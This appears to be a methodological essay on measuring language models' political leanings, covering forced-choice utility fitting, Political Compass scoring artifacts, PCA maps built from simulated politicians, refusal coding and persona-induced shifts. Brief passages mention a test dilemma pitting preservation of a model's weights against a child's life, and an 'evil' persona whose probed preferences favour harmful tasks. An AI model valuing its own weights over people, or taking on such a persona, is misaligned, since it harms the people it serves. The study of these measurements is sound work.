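The middle row is the useful one for an evaluator. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so that row uses only the priorities a model expressed when it could have answered neutrally. These predicted its choices elsewhere better than the full set of forced answers did, because forcing an answer had mixed firm priorities with arbitrary ones. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the match between priorities and choices also rose with capability in this condition (ρ = 0.58), but it showed no clear relation to capability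 when answers were forced on both sides.

The last row reflects a shortage of data more than the models' values. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal in about 70% of them. Discarding those answers leaves too few to rank sixteen values.

The order of the options could also have biased the answers, since "equal" was always third and "it depends" always fourth. Swapping the two values does not correct for any tendency to pick option D. The questions also encourage evasive answers, because few people could say whether privacy outranks truthfulness without a specific case. Policies are more specific, but neither study measured how often models decline to choose between them.

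The wording of the neutral option also matters. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites research on human respondents in which a middle category such as "maybe" introduced ambiguity rather than neutrality. A respondent may choose it because both answers seem equally good, because the answer depends on the circumstances, or to get past the question. An explicit option not to answer is different, and a questionnaire that combines all of these in one option moves the ambiguity of a forced choice to the middle of the scale.

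When a model gives neutral answers, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose that in 20 replies the model chooses the carbon tax 6 times, the vouchers twice, and says "no preference" 12 times. Leaving out the neutral replies, as Mahajan and colleagues do, gives the tax a frequency of 6/8, or 0.75. Counting each neutral reply as half a win for each option gives 12/20, or 0.60. The first figure is how often the model prefers the tax when it states a preference, and the second also reflects how often it states none. Both are valid, but a reader who sees only 0.75 can't tell that the model usually declined to choose.

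### Do forced choices mean anything outside the test?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected more generally that a person given a forced-choice question may think its premise is flawed, or want neither outcome, and still pick a letter because the form requires one. The answer would then have little to do with what that person would do if the choice were real, and the same may be true of a language model.

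One defense of forced choice comes from behavioral economics. Mazeika and colleagues describe it as a common technique for eliciting preferences, and cite experiments on bargaining and fairness that used it. In such experiments, people who don't care either way may tick the first box or pick at random. A random utility model, such as the Thurstonian model, treats both habits as indifference between the options. On this view, forced choice requires a response without creating a preference, and researchers can use the model to distinguish preferences from indifference.

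Subject to the doubts above about order effects, this answers the worry that a respondent is indifferent between the options, but not the worry that they reject both. Someone who must choose between abolishing the minimum wage and doubling it may have a strong and stable preference while opposing both. If they prefer doubling it, the resulting utilities will correctly rank that option higher, but an evaluator can't conclude from the ranking that they "support" it.

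Critics can also use the comparison with economics to support their case, since economists hear the same complaint about their own experiments, that answers given in a laboratory only show what people say in a laboratory. A deployed language model has a system prompt, documents and perhaps a long conversation in its context, and any of these could affect its choice more than rewording the question does. Defenders reply that hypothetical answers still matter, just as people are right to worry about a man who says he hates people from a certain country before he has harmed anyone.

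Mazeika and colleagues inserted their questions into long software-engineering transcripts and tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes over ten checkpoints. The utilities barely drifted, which suggests that length and technical clutter have little effect. But code is unrelated to political questions, and political context can change the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the asker's politics could reverse which party's voters a model's answers resembled.

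The prompt also calls the two options "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. It doesn't say that choosing one prevents the other. A model could read "The United States implements a national carbon tax", one of the listed outcomes, as news and respond to everything it suggests about Congress, fuel prices and the climate. An evaluator who wants a choice between policies should say in the prompt that one will pass and the other will not.

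The defense shows that a forced choice can measure which of two options a model prefers within a given format. Testing whether that preference guides anything outside the format requires evidence from what the model writes and does when it isn't given two options.

### The Political Compass Test

The criticism of forced formats in political testing goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024). The paper focused on the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements and two axes (economic left to right, and libertarian to authoritarian). The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. According to Wachter and colleagues' summary, models gave substantively different answers when they had to use this scale than when they could write freely.

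*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the same questionnaire to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Instead of the usual single prompt, it used 300 configurations for each combination of model, numerical precision and persona, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer keys and the order of the options. It read the probabilities of the four answers directly, so random sampling did not add to the differences.

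On average, the larger models leaned left and libertarian by default, as earlier studies had found. Changing only the language often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on scales that run from −10 to 10. Instruction wording and answer format also had appreciable effects, but placing the question before or after the options mattered less than language. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly closer to the center.

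Gemma 3 12B's default economic coordinate was −2.73, so a shift of this size from a change of language would not normally move it to the right of centre. But it could easily reverse the order of two models half a point apart, and rankings of "the most left-wing chatbot" depend on gaps like that.

The scoring also has problems. The questionnaire's weights are not public, so the researchers reconstructed them by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis, and one toward neither. A model that always picks the first option in the standard order, "strongly disagree", whatever the statement, gets an economic score of 0.0 and a social score of +4.36, which is markedly authoritarian.

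Averaging over reversed options and keys removes that artifact, but it puts every model that answers by position or at random at the exact center. Gemma 3 1B landed there. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of statements, which a moderate would be unlikely to do, and its answers pointed toward the libertarian left half the time, exactly the chance rate. For Gemma 3 27B, about 70% of answers pointed that way on both axes. As with ties in the policy choices, the average cannot distinguish a centrist from a model that isn't responding to the statements, so one has to look at the individual answers.

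Random answering also produces widely scattered scores. If all four answers are equally likely, the reconstructed weights give standard deviations of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis (variances of 3.91 and 1.54). A single run that puts a model at −2 on the economic axis is therefore only about one standard deviation from the average for random answering. Repeating the run many times reduces this noise but doesn't remove the influence of a prompt that all the runs share.

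*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined the settings used to generate answers separately from the content of the prompt. Standard generation settings had little effect on the scores, but the phrasing of the prompt changed them significantly. This fits the finding that GPT-4o's utilities were stable across temperatures. In the Gemma and Qwen study, the total variation in the larger models stayed roughly flat as temperature changed. A lower temperature made the answers look steadier from draw to draw but more sensitive to the prompt.

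Kamal and colleagues found a more troubling pattern in which further training moved the scores, but politically rich text did not move them differently from neutral text. If the test measured only political views, neutral text should have moved the scores less. The researchers argue that people don't change their answers because a question says "state your opinion" instead of "answer this question", or because they have just read some mathematical formulae, and they doubt that the test is valid for models that do. Alternatively, any further training might weaken the effects of the developer's original tuning, including any political lean. The test could then be measuring a real change, though the content of the training text would not explain it.

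In the Gemma and Qwen study, models also wrote free replies in English, and the same model then matched each reply to one of the four options. Ordinary chat gave positions somewhat further left and more libertarian than multiple choice, but the differences could have been due to chance. When Qwen models reasoned before replying, the differences grew to 1.91 points on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one. Only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison, so these figures are rough. They are still evidence against the idea that the forced format creates the left-libertarian lean, because the lean here was larger without it.

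Khan and colleagues found that format also mattered in a simulated hiring task, where models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone. On the contrast between indulgence and restraint, the models' ratings clustered at 1 when they answered directly, but they favored 4 when they had to explain themselves first. The models also tended to show more extreme preferences when they compared two letters side by side than when they rated each letter alone. Utilities calculated from pairwise choices may therefore overstate how strongly a model would distinguish two policies it considered separately.

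### Stable rankings and unstable answers

Mazeika and colleagues report results that seem to contradict much of this. They translated their questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and compared the fitted utilities with the English ones. They also changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typos, rephrased the question ("Which of these choices would you select?") and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or One and Two. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. However, they tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini this way, and their baseline, a set of randomly generated utilities, is easy to beat.

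The correlations can be high and the single answers unstable at the same time. Suppose the utilities under two wordings follow normal distributions and correlate at r. The share of policy pairs whose order differs between the wordings is then arccos(r)/π. For r = 0.95, which sounds like near-perfect agreement, this is 10%, or about 1,130 of the 11,175 pairs in a list of 150 policies. The reversals are concentrated among close pairs:

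| Gap under the first wording, in standard deviations | Chance that the second wording reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.6% |

Rephrasing a question about one contested pair may well change a model's choice, but correlating its complete rankings under the two phrasings shows almost no change, and both results are accurate.

Testing robustness on a varied list can also hide how much wording affects the political items. Suppose a long list mixes policies with unrelated items such as asteroids and kayaks. Its utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.95 across wordings, so wording contributes a variance of 0.05. If the policies alone have a standard deviation of 0.4, their variance is 0.16. With the same wording noise, their utilities correlate across wordings at only (0.16 − 0.05)/0.16, or about 0.69, and roughly a quarter of policy pairs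 change order. The evaluator therefore has to run the robustness check on the political items separately.

A model's political position can also shift while the correlation between its utilities before and after translation stays high. Suppose a list has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing proposals, and a model gives both groups the same average utility. If translation raises every left-wing proposal by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers every right-wing one by the same amount, the two sets of utilities still correlate at 0.98, but the model now favors left-wing proposals by 0.4 standard deviations on average.

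Something like this seems to happen across languages. In the Gemma and Qwen study, translation shifted the personas' coordinates but usually kept their positions relative to each other, so a model playing a left-libertarian remained on the correct side of one playing a right-wing authoritarian. The researchers conclude that the models apply one broadly shared political picture in all 14 languages, and that the language used changes the coordinates they get.

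Khan and colleagues also found shifts in the average answer. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o, questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its letter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human averages of different countries. Two researchers using different formats could therefore match the same model to different countries.

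High correlations justify saying that a model ranks outcomes in much the same way however one asks, but they aren't enough to justify reporting its political position to a decimal place or calling one model more left-wing than another based on a single prompt.

### A checklist for evaluators

1. Put every pair to the model in both orders, and keep the two counts separate. Publish the share of pairs on which the model gave the same letter both times, because those ties need a different explanation from pairs on which it wavered.

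2. Run the list again with a way out. Offer "no preference", "it depends" and "I would rather not answer" as separate options, and rotate their places in the list. Fit utilities to the choices the model volunteers and see whether the political position survives.

3. Paraphrase the question and the proposals, translate them into at least one other language, and state in some versions that only one of the two policies will pass. Fit each version separately before pooling, since pooling hides a consistent shift.

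4. Let the model answer a sample of the questions in its own words. Ask people to mark which policy each reply favors, if any, or check an automatic coder against their judgments.

5. Report the spread along with the average. Readers need the range of positions across versions, the share of pairs whose winner changed, and the result that the same procedure gives for a respondent answering at random.

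## Placing models on a map with simulated politicians

A list of 150 utilities shows which proposals a language model prefers, but not whether those preferences are left-wing or right-wing. To find out, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer the same questions in the role of well-known politicians, and compared each model's default answers with those of the simulated politicians. This avoided labeling every proposal by hand, which would have made the result depend on the researcher's own idea of left and right.

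### The policies and the politicians

The 150 proposals cover areas such as healthcare, education and immigration. The reference points are more than 30 individual politicians and party averages, all simulated by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The published example of a persona prompt puts "You are Joe Biden." before the usual question and adds no biography, party or voting record, so the answers depend on what Llama associates with the name.

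Fitting turns the choices of each simulated politician and language model into a list of 150 utilities, one per policy. To plot these lists in two dimensions, Mazeika and colleagues pooled those of the politicians and the models and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the lists differ most.

### A map with two policies

Suppose there are only two policies, a carbon tax and a school-voucher scheme. A left-wing politician has utilities (1, −1), a right-wing politician has (−1, 1), and a language model has (0, 0).

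PCA first subtracts the average list. Here the average is (0, 0), so nothing changes. It then looks for two weights, a and b, with a² + b² = 1, that spread the entities out as far as possible when each entity's score is a times its first utility plus b times its second. The left-wing politician scores a − b, the right-wing one b − a, and the model 0. The squared scores add up to 2(a − b)², which is largest when the weights are 0.71 and −0.71. The method doesn't determine which end is which, so the researcher can flip the signs to put the left-wing politician on the left:

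| Entity | Utilities | Position on the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing politician | (1, −1) | −1.41 |
| Language model | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Right-wing politician | (−1, 1) | +1.41 |

The model lands exactly in the middle. With 150 policies, the calculation is the same but uses 150 weights. A second axis, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

On the real map, the first axis clearly separated left from right, although the method wasn't designed to do so. According to the chart's labels, this axis accounts for about 70% of the variance and the second for about 7%. Most of the language models formed a tight cluster, which Mazeika and colleagues consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. They also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data is why.

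How close together the models appear on the map depends on how far apart the simulated politicians are. If Llama exaggerates the distance between the parties, the map has to cover a wider range, and real differences between the models look small.

### Several ways to reach the middle

The model in the example could have utilities of (0, 0) because it compared the two policies and rated them equally good. As with the ties discussed earlier, a model that always answered "A" or answered at random would get the same utilities. So would a model that refused every question, if the researcher recorded each refusal as half a vote for each option. All four models would appear on the map as perfect centrists.

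A model with strong views can also have a position of 0. With two immigration policies added, the left-wing politician has (1, −1, 1, −1) and the right-wing one has (−1, 1, −1, 1). A model with (1, −1, −1, 1) has a position of 0 because it agrees completely with the left on the first two policies and with the right on the other two.

The map can also miss strong preferences. Suppose both politicians give another policy a utility of 1, and the researcher computes the axis from the politicians alone. Since they don't differ on this policy, it gets a weight of zero. A model could rate it at −3, far below anyone else, without moving on the axis. A position near the center therefore shows only that a model's ranking has little to do with what divides these politicians. The model might be ranking the proposals by cost.

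Models rarely refuse every time, but partial refusals can still make their views look milder than they are. Suppose a model picks the left-wing policy of a pair 95% of the time when it answers, but refuses in 60% of runs. If each refusal counts as half a vote, the recorded frequency is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.68. With variances that add up to 1, this lowers the estimated gap in utility from 1.64 to 0.47. If the model refused equally often on every pair, standardizing its utilities would remove most of this distortion. But if it refuses mainly on abortion and immigration, it will appear to have mild views on the issues that separate the parties.

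A researcher can measure how much the coding of refusals affects a model's position by fitting the utilities twice, once counting every refusal as a vote for the more left-wing policy and once as a vote for the more right-wing one. The farther apart the two resulting positions are, the more the model's place on the map depends on the coding rule.

### Newer models on fixed axes

In the original map, the models helped determine the axes and the average that PCA subtracts, so adding ten similar left-leaning models would shift the center towards them and make them look more moderate. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, avoided this by computing the axes from the politicians alone and then placing the models on them.

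They used 136 policies in 18 categories and the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues had released for 38 simulated politicians and parties. On these lists the first axis accounts for 76.6% of the variance. They put new questions only to the language models, asking which of two policies each would prefer the US government to implement. These are the coordinates they give for 16 entities, in order along the first axis:

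| Entity | Type | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Simulated | −11.6 | +2.1 |
| Bernie Sanders | Simulated | −11.4 | +1.6 |
| Elizabeth Warren | Simulated | −10.5 | +0.6 |
| Kamala Harris | Simulated | −9.6 | −0.3 |
| Joe Biden | Simulated | −9.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Language model | −8.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Language model | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | Language model | −5.0 | −2.0 |
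| Claude Opus 4.7 | Language model | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| Tulsi Gabbard | Simulated | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Language model | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| Mitt Romney | Simulated | +9.5 | −2.6 |
| Donald Trump | Simulated | +9.7 | −0.4 |
| Mitch McConnell | Simulated | +10.3 | −0.6 |
| Ted Cruz | Simulated | +10.6 | +1.2 |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Simulated | +10.6 | +1.9 |

The newer models are spread out. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 are 11 points apart, half the distance between Ocasio-Cortez and Greene. Models from three of the four developers still fall on the Democratic side. Grok is to the right of zero, but less than a third as far from it as Romney, the closest politician on that side.

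Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to choose between policies, and Phan and colleagues recorded each refusal as half a vote for each policy. Its coordinate of −5.0 could therefore reflect milder preferences than GPT-5.5's, more refusals, or both. Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0 after training meant to make it treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Claude and Qwen may have reached −5.0 for different reasons, so the match is no evidence that they have similar politics.

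Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often that Phan and colleagues left it out. It almost always declined to choose when the estimated utilities of a pair were close, and the fitting procedure focuses on such pairs in its later rounds. Leaving it out was better than recording its refusals as half votes. That would probably have placed Gemini nearer the center, and a reader could have mistaken it for one of the most balanced models on the map.

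The politicians and the models may also have answered different questions. Mazeika and colleagues describe asking which of two "states of the world" the respondent would prefer, whereas Phan and colleagues asked what the government should do. The newer wording is clearer, but any effect of the change in wording would show up as a difference between models and politicians.

The second axis can't support much interpretation, because the first accounts for over three quarters of the variance. Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Cruz and Greene are at the top of the second axis and Biden and Romney at the bottom, so some readers take it to measure extremism and others populism. The pattern may also be an artifact of PCA. When entities differ mainly along one line, PCA often bends that line into an arch, with both ends on one side of the second axis and the middle on the other. Gabbard doesn't fit this explanation,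 since she is in the middle of the first axis but not at the bottom of the second.

### What the portraits have in common

Llama generated all the simulated politicians, and its knowledge cutoff is December 1, 2023. Gabbard, for example, left the Democratic Party in 2022 and joined the Republicans in October 2024, so Llama's training data could cover the first change but not the second. Phan and colleagues repeat the earlier warning that such simulations may be out of date. A later cutoff wouldn't solve the more basic problem that nobody has compared these 38 lists with what the politicians support.

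Clear separation on the map cannot replace that comparison. Suppose the simulator gave every Democrat the same list and every Republican its exact opposite. The first axis would then account for 100% of the variance, and the map would look perfect but show nothing to distinguish members of the same party. The high share of variance on the first axis could therefore reflect caricature as easily as accuracy. Romney, a Republican known for breaking with his party, is only 1.1 points from Greene on an axis where the politicians span 22 points.

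Mazeika and colleagues also report correlations between the simulated politicians' utilities, which range from 0.13 for Sanders and Trump to 0.98 for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The order makes sense, but 0.98 is so high that Llama may be simulating Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in almost the same way.

The second figure is puzzling because it is positive, while one would expect politicians who disagree about most things to have a clearly negative correlation. Suppose that each politician's utilities are the sum of two uncorrelated parts, one that both politicians share and one on which they are exact opposites. Their correlation is then the shared part's proportion of the variance minus the opposed part's, so a correlation of 0.13 requires the shared part to make up 56.5% of the variance.

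The list of outcomes may explain much of this. *Utility Engineering* doesn't specify which outcomes the correlations cover, and the sample prompt beside them is not about policy. In that prompt, Joe Biden has to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. If the list included outcomes like these, Sanders and Trump would agree on many of them for reasons unrelated to politics.

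The newer coordinates allow a rough check of this explanation. If each politician's utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the 136 policies, the squared distance between two politicians is 2 × 136 × (1 − r), where r is their correlation. Sanders and Trump are 21.1 points apart on the first axis alone, so r is at most 1 − 21.1²/272, or −0.64. On that assumption, the two simulated politicians disagree sharply about policy, and the 0.13 must come from a different list. A wider spread of utilities would raise the limit on r, but Mazeika and colleagues say their utilities run from about −3 to 3, which fits a standard deviation near 1.

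Even with a correlation of −0.64, the shared part makes up 18% of the variance. Some of it could be real consensus, since Democrats and Republicans do agree on some proposals. But some could also come from Llama's own preferences. If Llama rates carefully worded, moderate proposals highly by default, it may favor them slightly whether it is simulating Sanders or Trump. Both explanations produce the same correlation. To separate them, a researcher could first check whether the shared part resembles Llama's default utilities, and then simulate the same politicians with another developer's model. Agreement that appears only in Llama's simulations probably comes from Llama. The consensus is more likely to be real if the policies that both simulated politicians favor also win votes from both real parties.

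### Checking the portraits against voting records

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison for European politicians. They collected 27,770 votes by 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 important proposals from 2024, and had language models vote on the same proposals in the role of each member. Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that simulated the American politicians, gave the best results. Its training data end before the first of the votes, so it can't have memorized them.

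Each persona included the member's name, age, country, national party and European group. The researchers described each proposal using speeches that the groups' representatives had given in the debate, with names and parties removed. Because about 77% of the real votes were in favor, accuracy alone would be misleading, so they used a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both false predictions and missed votes for each option. Always predicting a vote in favor scores 0.666, and Llama scored 0.793. Llama also predicted a group's majority position correctly in 86% of cases.

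The predictions were best for the center-left, liberal and green groups and worst for the groups furthest to the left and right. Llama also predicted too many votes in favor and almost no abstentions. Without a persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, a record closest to those of the social-democratic and liberal groups. This default position seems to have shifted its predictions for the most distant personas towards those groups.

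Another possible explanation is that about two thirds of the speeches supported the proposal under discussion. When the researchers replaced them with generated speeches that took the opposite side, the tendency to vote in favor became a slight tendency to vote against. The members of the far-left and far-right groups shifted the most. So at least part of the error came from how the proposal was described. Kreutner and colleagues' results are encouraging for portraits of mainstream politicians, but they give good reason to distrust portraits of politicians at the ends of an axis, such as Sanders and Greene in the United States.

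There is evidence that language models can place US senators roughly where they stand politically. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), ChatGPT compared senators in pairs, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used left-right score based on votes in Congress. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) found a correlation of 0.97 with the same score and attributes much of it to how easily every method can tell the two parties apart. Tests of simulated politicians should therefore report the correlation within each party. Both studies asked models about senators rather than asking them to speak as senators, and a model that places a senator accurately may still simulate that senator badly.

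Real voting records can replace the simulated politicians. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 language models to vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions on which 1,327 members of Congress had voted since 2007. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and to answer yay, nay or abstain. The politicians' positions on the resulting scale come from their own votes, but the models' positions still depend on the prompt, and Aldahoul and colleagues describe them as specific to the role the model was given. As a check, they removed the role, and their main conclusions broadly held.

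Votes in Congress also have limitations. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) points out that parties control which bills reach the floor, so the record may poorly represent factions without that power, and that some legislators abstain for strategic reasons. If a senator never got to vote on a proposal to abolish the federal death penalty, researchers can't use it to learn the senator's views. A vote on a large bill doesn't show which of its parts the senator wanted.

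To fill some of these gaps, a researcher could use party platforms, co-sponsored bills and public statements to mark each of the 150 proposals as supported, opposed or unknown for each politician. Given a pair of one supported and one opposed proposal, the simulated politician should choose the supported one. If a senator has supported 40 of the proposals and opposed 40, this gives 1,600 testable pairs, about 14% of all possible pairs. The test would not show how the senator would rank two proposals that they support, but it would be enough to detect an inaccurate simulation.

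### Where is the center?

Even if the portraits were perfect, the zero point on the map would depend on who is included. If we add a second left-wing politician to the two-policy example, with the same utilities as the first, and compute the axis from the politicians alone, the average moves to the left. The two left-wing politicians are then at −0.94 and the right-wing one is at +1.89. The model with utilities of (0, 0) is now "right of center" at +0.47, although its answers haven't changed.

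The choice of policies matters just as much. A model could agree with the left on every economic proposal and with the right on every immigration proposal. If the list contains 100 economic proposals and 36 immigration proposals, all weighted equally, the model lands almost halfway from the center to the left end of the axis. Swapping the two counts puts it equally far to the right.

Soon after the map was published, critics said they saw no reason to treat the average of its politicians as a neutral point that models ought to move towards. The politicians all come from the United States and from one period, the map doesn't weight them by how many people they represent, and most people who use language models are not American. A model's preference on an issue might also be right, in which case moving it to the center would make it worse.

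Mazeika and colleagues say that their map is not a standard political compass and that its axes have no predefined meaning. But when training on a simulated citizen assembly moved a model on the map, they described it as less biased, which requires some idea of where an unbiased model would be. Phan and colleagues are more explicit about this difficulty. They call their trained model's preferences "more centrist", but add that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

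The disagreement is partly about whether neutrality has a definition. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, sees an urgent need for a clear and consistent definition. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political neutrality is not well defined, so "political bias", meaning deviation from neutrality, can't be either. They prefer to describe a model's pattern of positions rather than measure its distance from a neutral point.

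Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Political scientists similarly debate whether voters who look moderate mostly have no opinions, hold centrist ones, or hold strong opinions on different issues that cancel out. Most models were about as inconsistent across issues as the median voter. For a model this inconsistent, a separate position for each issue is more informative than an average close to zero.

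An evaluator can avoid part of the dispute by describing positions relative to named reference points. "GPT-5.5 is 1.4 points to the right of the simulated Joe Biden" stays true if someone moves the zero point, unlike "GPT-5.5 is 8 points left of center." Either statement can become false if new politicians or policies change the direction of the axis, so the evaluator should also publish the full lists of politicians and policies.

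## How far a persona moves a model from its default position

To measure how far a persona moves a language model, a researcher first has to know the model's political position without one. Audits published in 2026 mostly place this default position left of center, but how far left depends a good deal on the test used.

### Where models start

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online questionnaires, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, 25 of the 26 scored in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant. The average scores were −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.3 on the social axis. Economic scores ranged from −6.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.4 for xAI's Grok 4.

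The one model outside that quarter was Cohere's Command R, with a social score of +0.6. Its score varied by about 0.8 points (one standard deviation) between identical runs, so it could easily have fallen inside the quarter. Grok is a firmer exception because it doesn't depend on one questionnaire. On SapplyValues, a 46-item questionnaire with three axes, Grok 4 was the only model to the right of zero on economics. Grok 4.1 Fast, tested separately, scored +3.0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test. Grok 4.3 was the rightmost language model on the map of simulated politicians.

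The label "libertarian" is less well supported than "left", and models that score as libertarian on the Political Compass Test are better described as culturally progressive. SapplyValues measures authority and cultural progressivism on separate axes. Across the 26 models, the social axis of the Political Compass Test tracked progressivism (an absolute correlation of 0.64) and had almost no relation to authority (0.05). On the authority axis, 21 of the 26 models scored on the pro-authority side of zero, usually by a point or two.

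A model's score also depends on how researchers read its answers. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored −3.7 and −3.9 on the two axes when it wrote its answers out, but −1.0 and −1.3 when Sakhawat and colleagues took the most probable answer from its token probabilities. With the second method, Llama 3 70B scored −0.5 on economics before instruction tuning and −4.2 after, which suggests that tuning can produce much of the lean. In the 8B version, tuning moved the score by less than half a point.

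For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, along with each party's vote, and had models vote on them. The models saw only the clause that proposes an action, because the preamble usually argues for that action.

The researchers placed the models using partial least squares, a method related to PCA. It finds directions in the votes that track political scientists' ratings of the parties on economics and culture. When the researchers left out one party at a time, the method predicted that party's ratings well from its votes, explaining 81–97% of the variance.

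In all three countries the models stood in the center or center-left, well away from conservative and far-right parties. In Spain they were closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. In the Netherlands, on a scale from 0 to 10, they scored roughly 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. The models lean much more strongly on questionnaires. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since most were small and none was newer than 2024. A model that voted without regard to content could also land near the middle. This method usefully compares models with parties that had to take a position on the same proposals, but "center-left" then means something different in the Netherlands than in Spain.

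### Two hundred thousand personas

The largest study of persona prompts is by Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They gave seven open-weight models 200,000 short synthetic descriptions of people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French documentary filmmaker, and had each model complete the Political Compass Test as each person. With the repetitions described below, this produced more than 260 million answers.

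Most personas stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map, but they covered more of the map in larger models. They covered 14–35% of it in the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 37–49% in the three with 70 billion or more. Personas connected with business tended to land to the right of the model's average, and those connected with history to the left. A job description can therefore move a model's political position even if it never mentions politics.

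The researchers then added either "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description and measured how far each persona moved from its own earlier position. These are the average shifts, with negative numbers for movement toward the left or toward liberty:

| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic, social | "Right-authoritarian": economic, social |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68, −1.25 | +1.42, +2.66 |
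| Zephyr 7B | +1.12, −1.09 | +1.82, +1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83, −0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74, −0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02, −1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90, −1.89 | +5.20, +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77, −2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 |

The "right-authoritarian" label moved the three large models three to four times as far from their default positions as the "left-libertarian" label did.

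Much of this asymmetry could come from the starting point. If Qwen2.5 72B's personas start at −4 on the economic axis, they have 6 points of room on the left and 14 on the right. A shift of −1.77 then uses 30% of the available room and a shift of +5.55 uses 40%, so the rightward shift is about three times as large in points but only 1.3 times as large as a share of the room. Asking for left-libertarian answers should also have little effect on a persona that already gives them. Only real people's answers can show whether the 5.55-point shift is accurate or exaggerated.

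On the economic axis, three of the four small models moved the wrong way, to the *right*, under the left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right than it did under the right-authoritarian label. In American politics "libertarian" usually suggests free markets, so these models may have responded to that word and not to "left". If so, the label's wording partly explains the shifts, and an evaluator could check this by repeating the test with "socialist" or "progressive".

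All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Bernardelle and colleagues report that personas moved OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in similar directions in a small check, but they don't base any claims on it.

### Separate utilities for each persona

A questionnaire reduces a persona to two coordinates, which can hide how much its ranking of individual options has changed. Gilg and colleagues kept the full ranking by fitting separate utilities for each persona, but they used tasks rather than policies as the options. They offered models two requests at a time, drawn from categories including math problems, ordinary chat and harmful instructions, and recorded which one the model chose to complete. The results are therefore evidence about how a persona changes a model's preferences in general, but they don't measure its political position.

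A persona can move a model far from its default position. The default ranking is almost useless for predicting the "evil" persona's ranking, since the correlation between them, mentioned earlier, is −0.15.

The researchers also tested whether each persona has its own internal representation of what it prefers. They trained linear probes on the model's activations under one persona and applied them under another. If a probe had learned only the first persona's preferences, its predictions should correlate with the second persona's utilities no more strongly than the first persona's utilities do. The predictions correlated more strongly than that for all 42 ordered pairs of different personas.

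A probe trained on the default choices of Google's Gemma-3-27B scored harmless tasks above harmful ones by 4.52 when the model had no persona. When the model had an evil persona, the same probe scored harmful tasks higher by 1.15. A comparison probe that used only the text of the conversation still scored harmless tasks higher, so the wording of the persona prompt doesn't easily explain the reversal.

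The signal also affects choices. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. On average across six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when they subtracted the direction and about 95% of the time when they added it.

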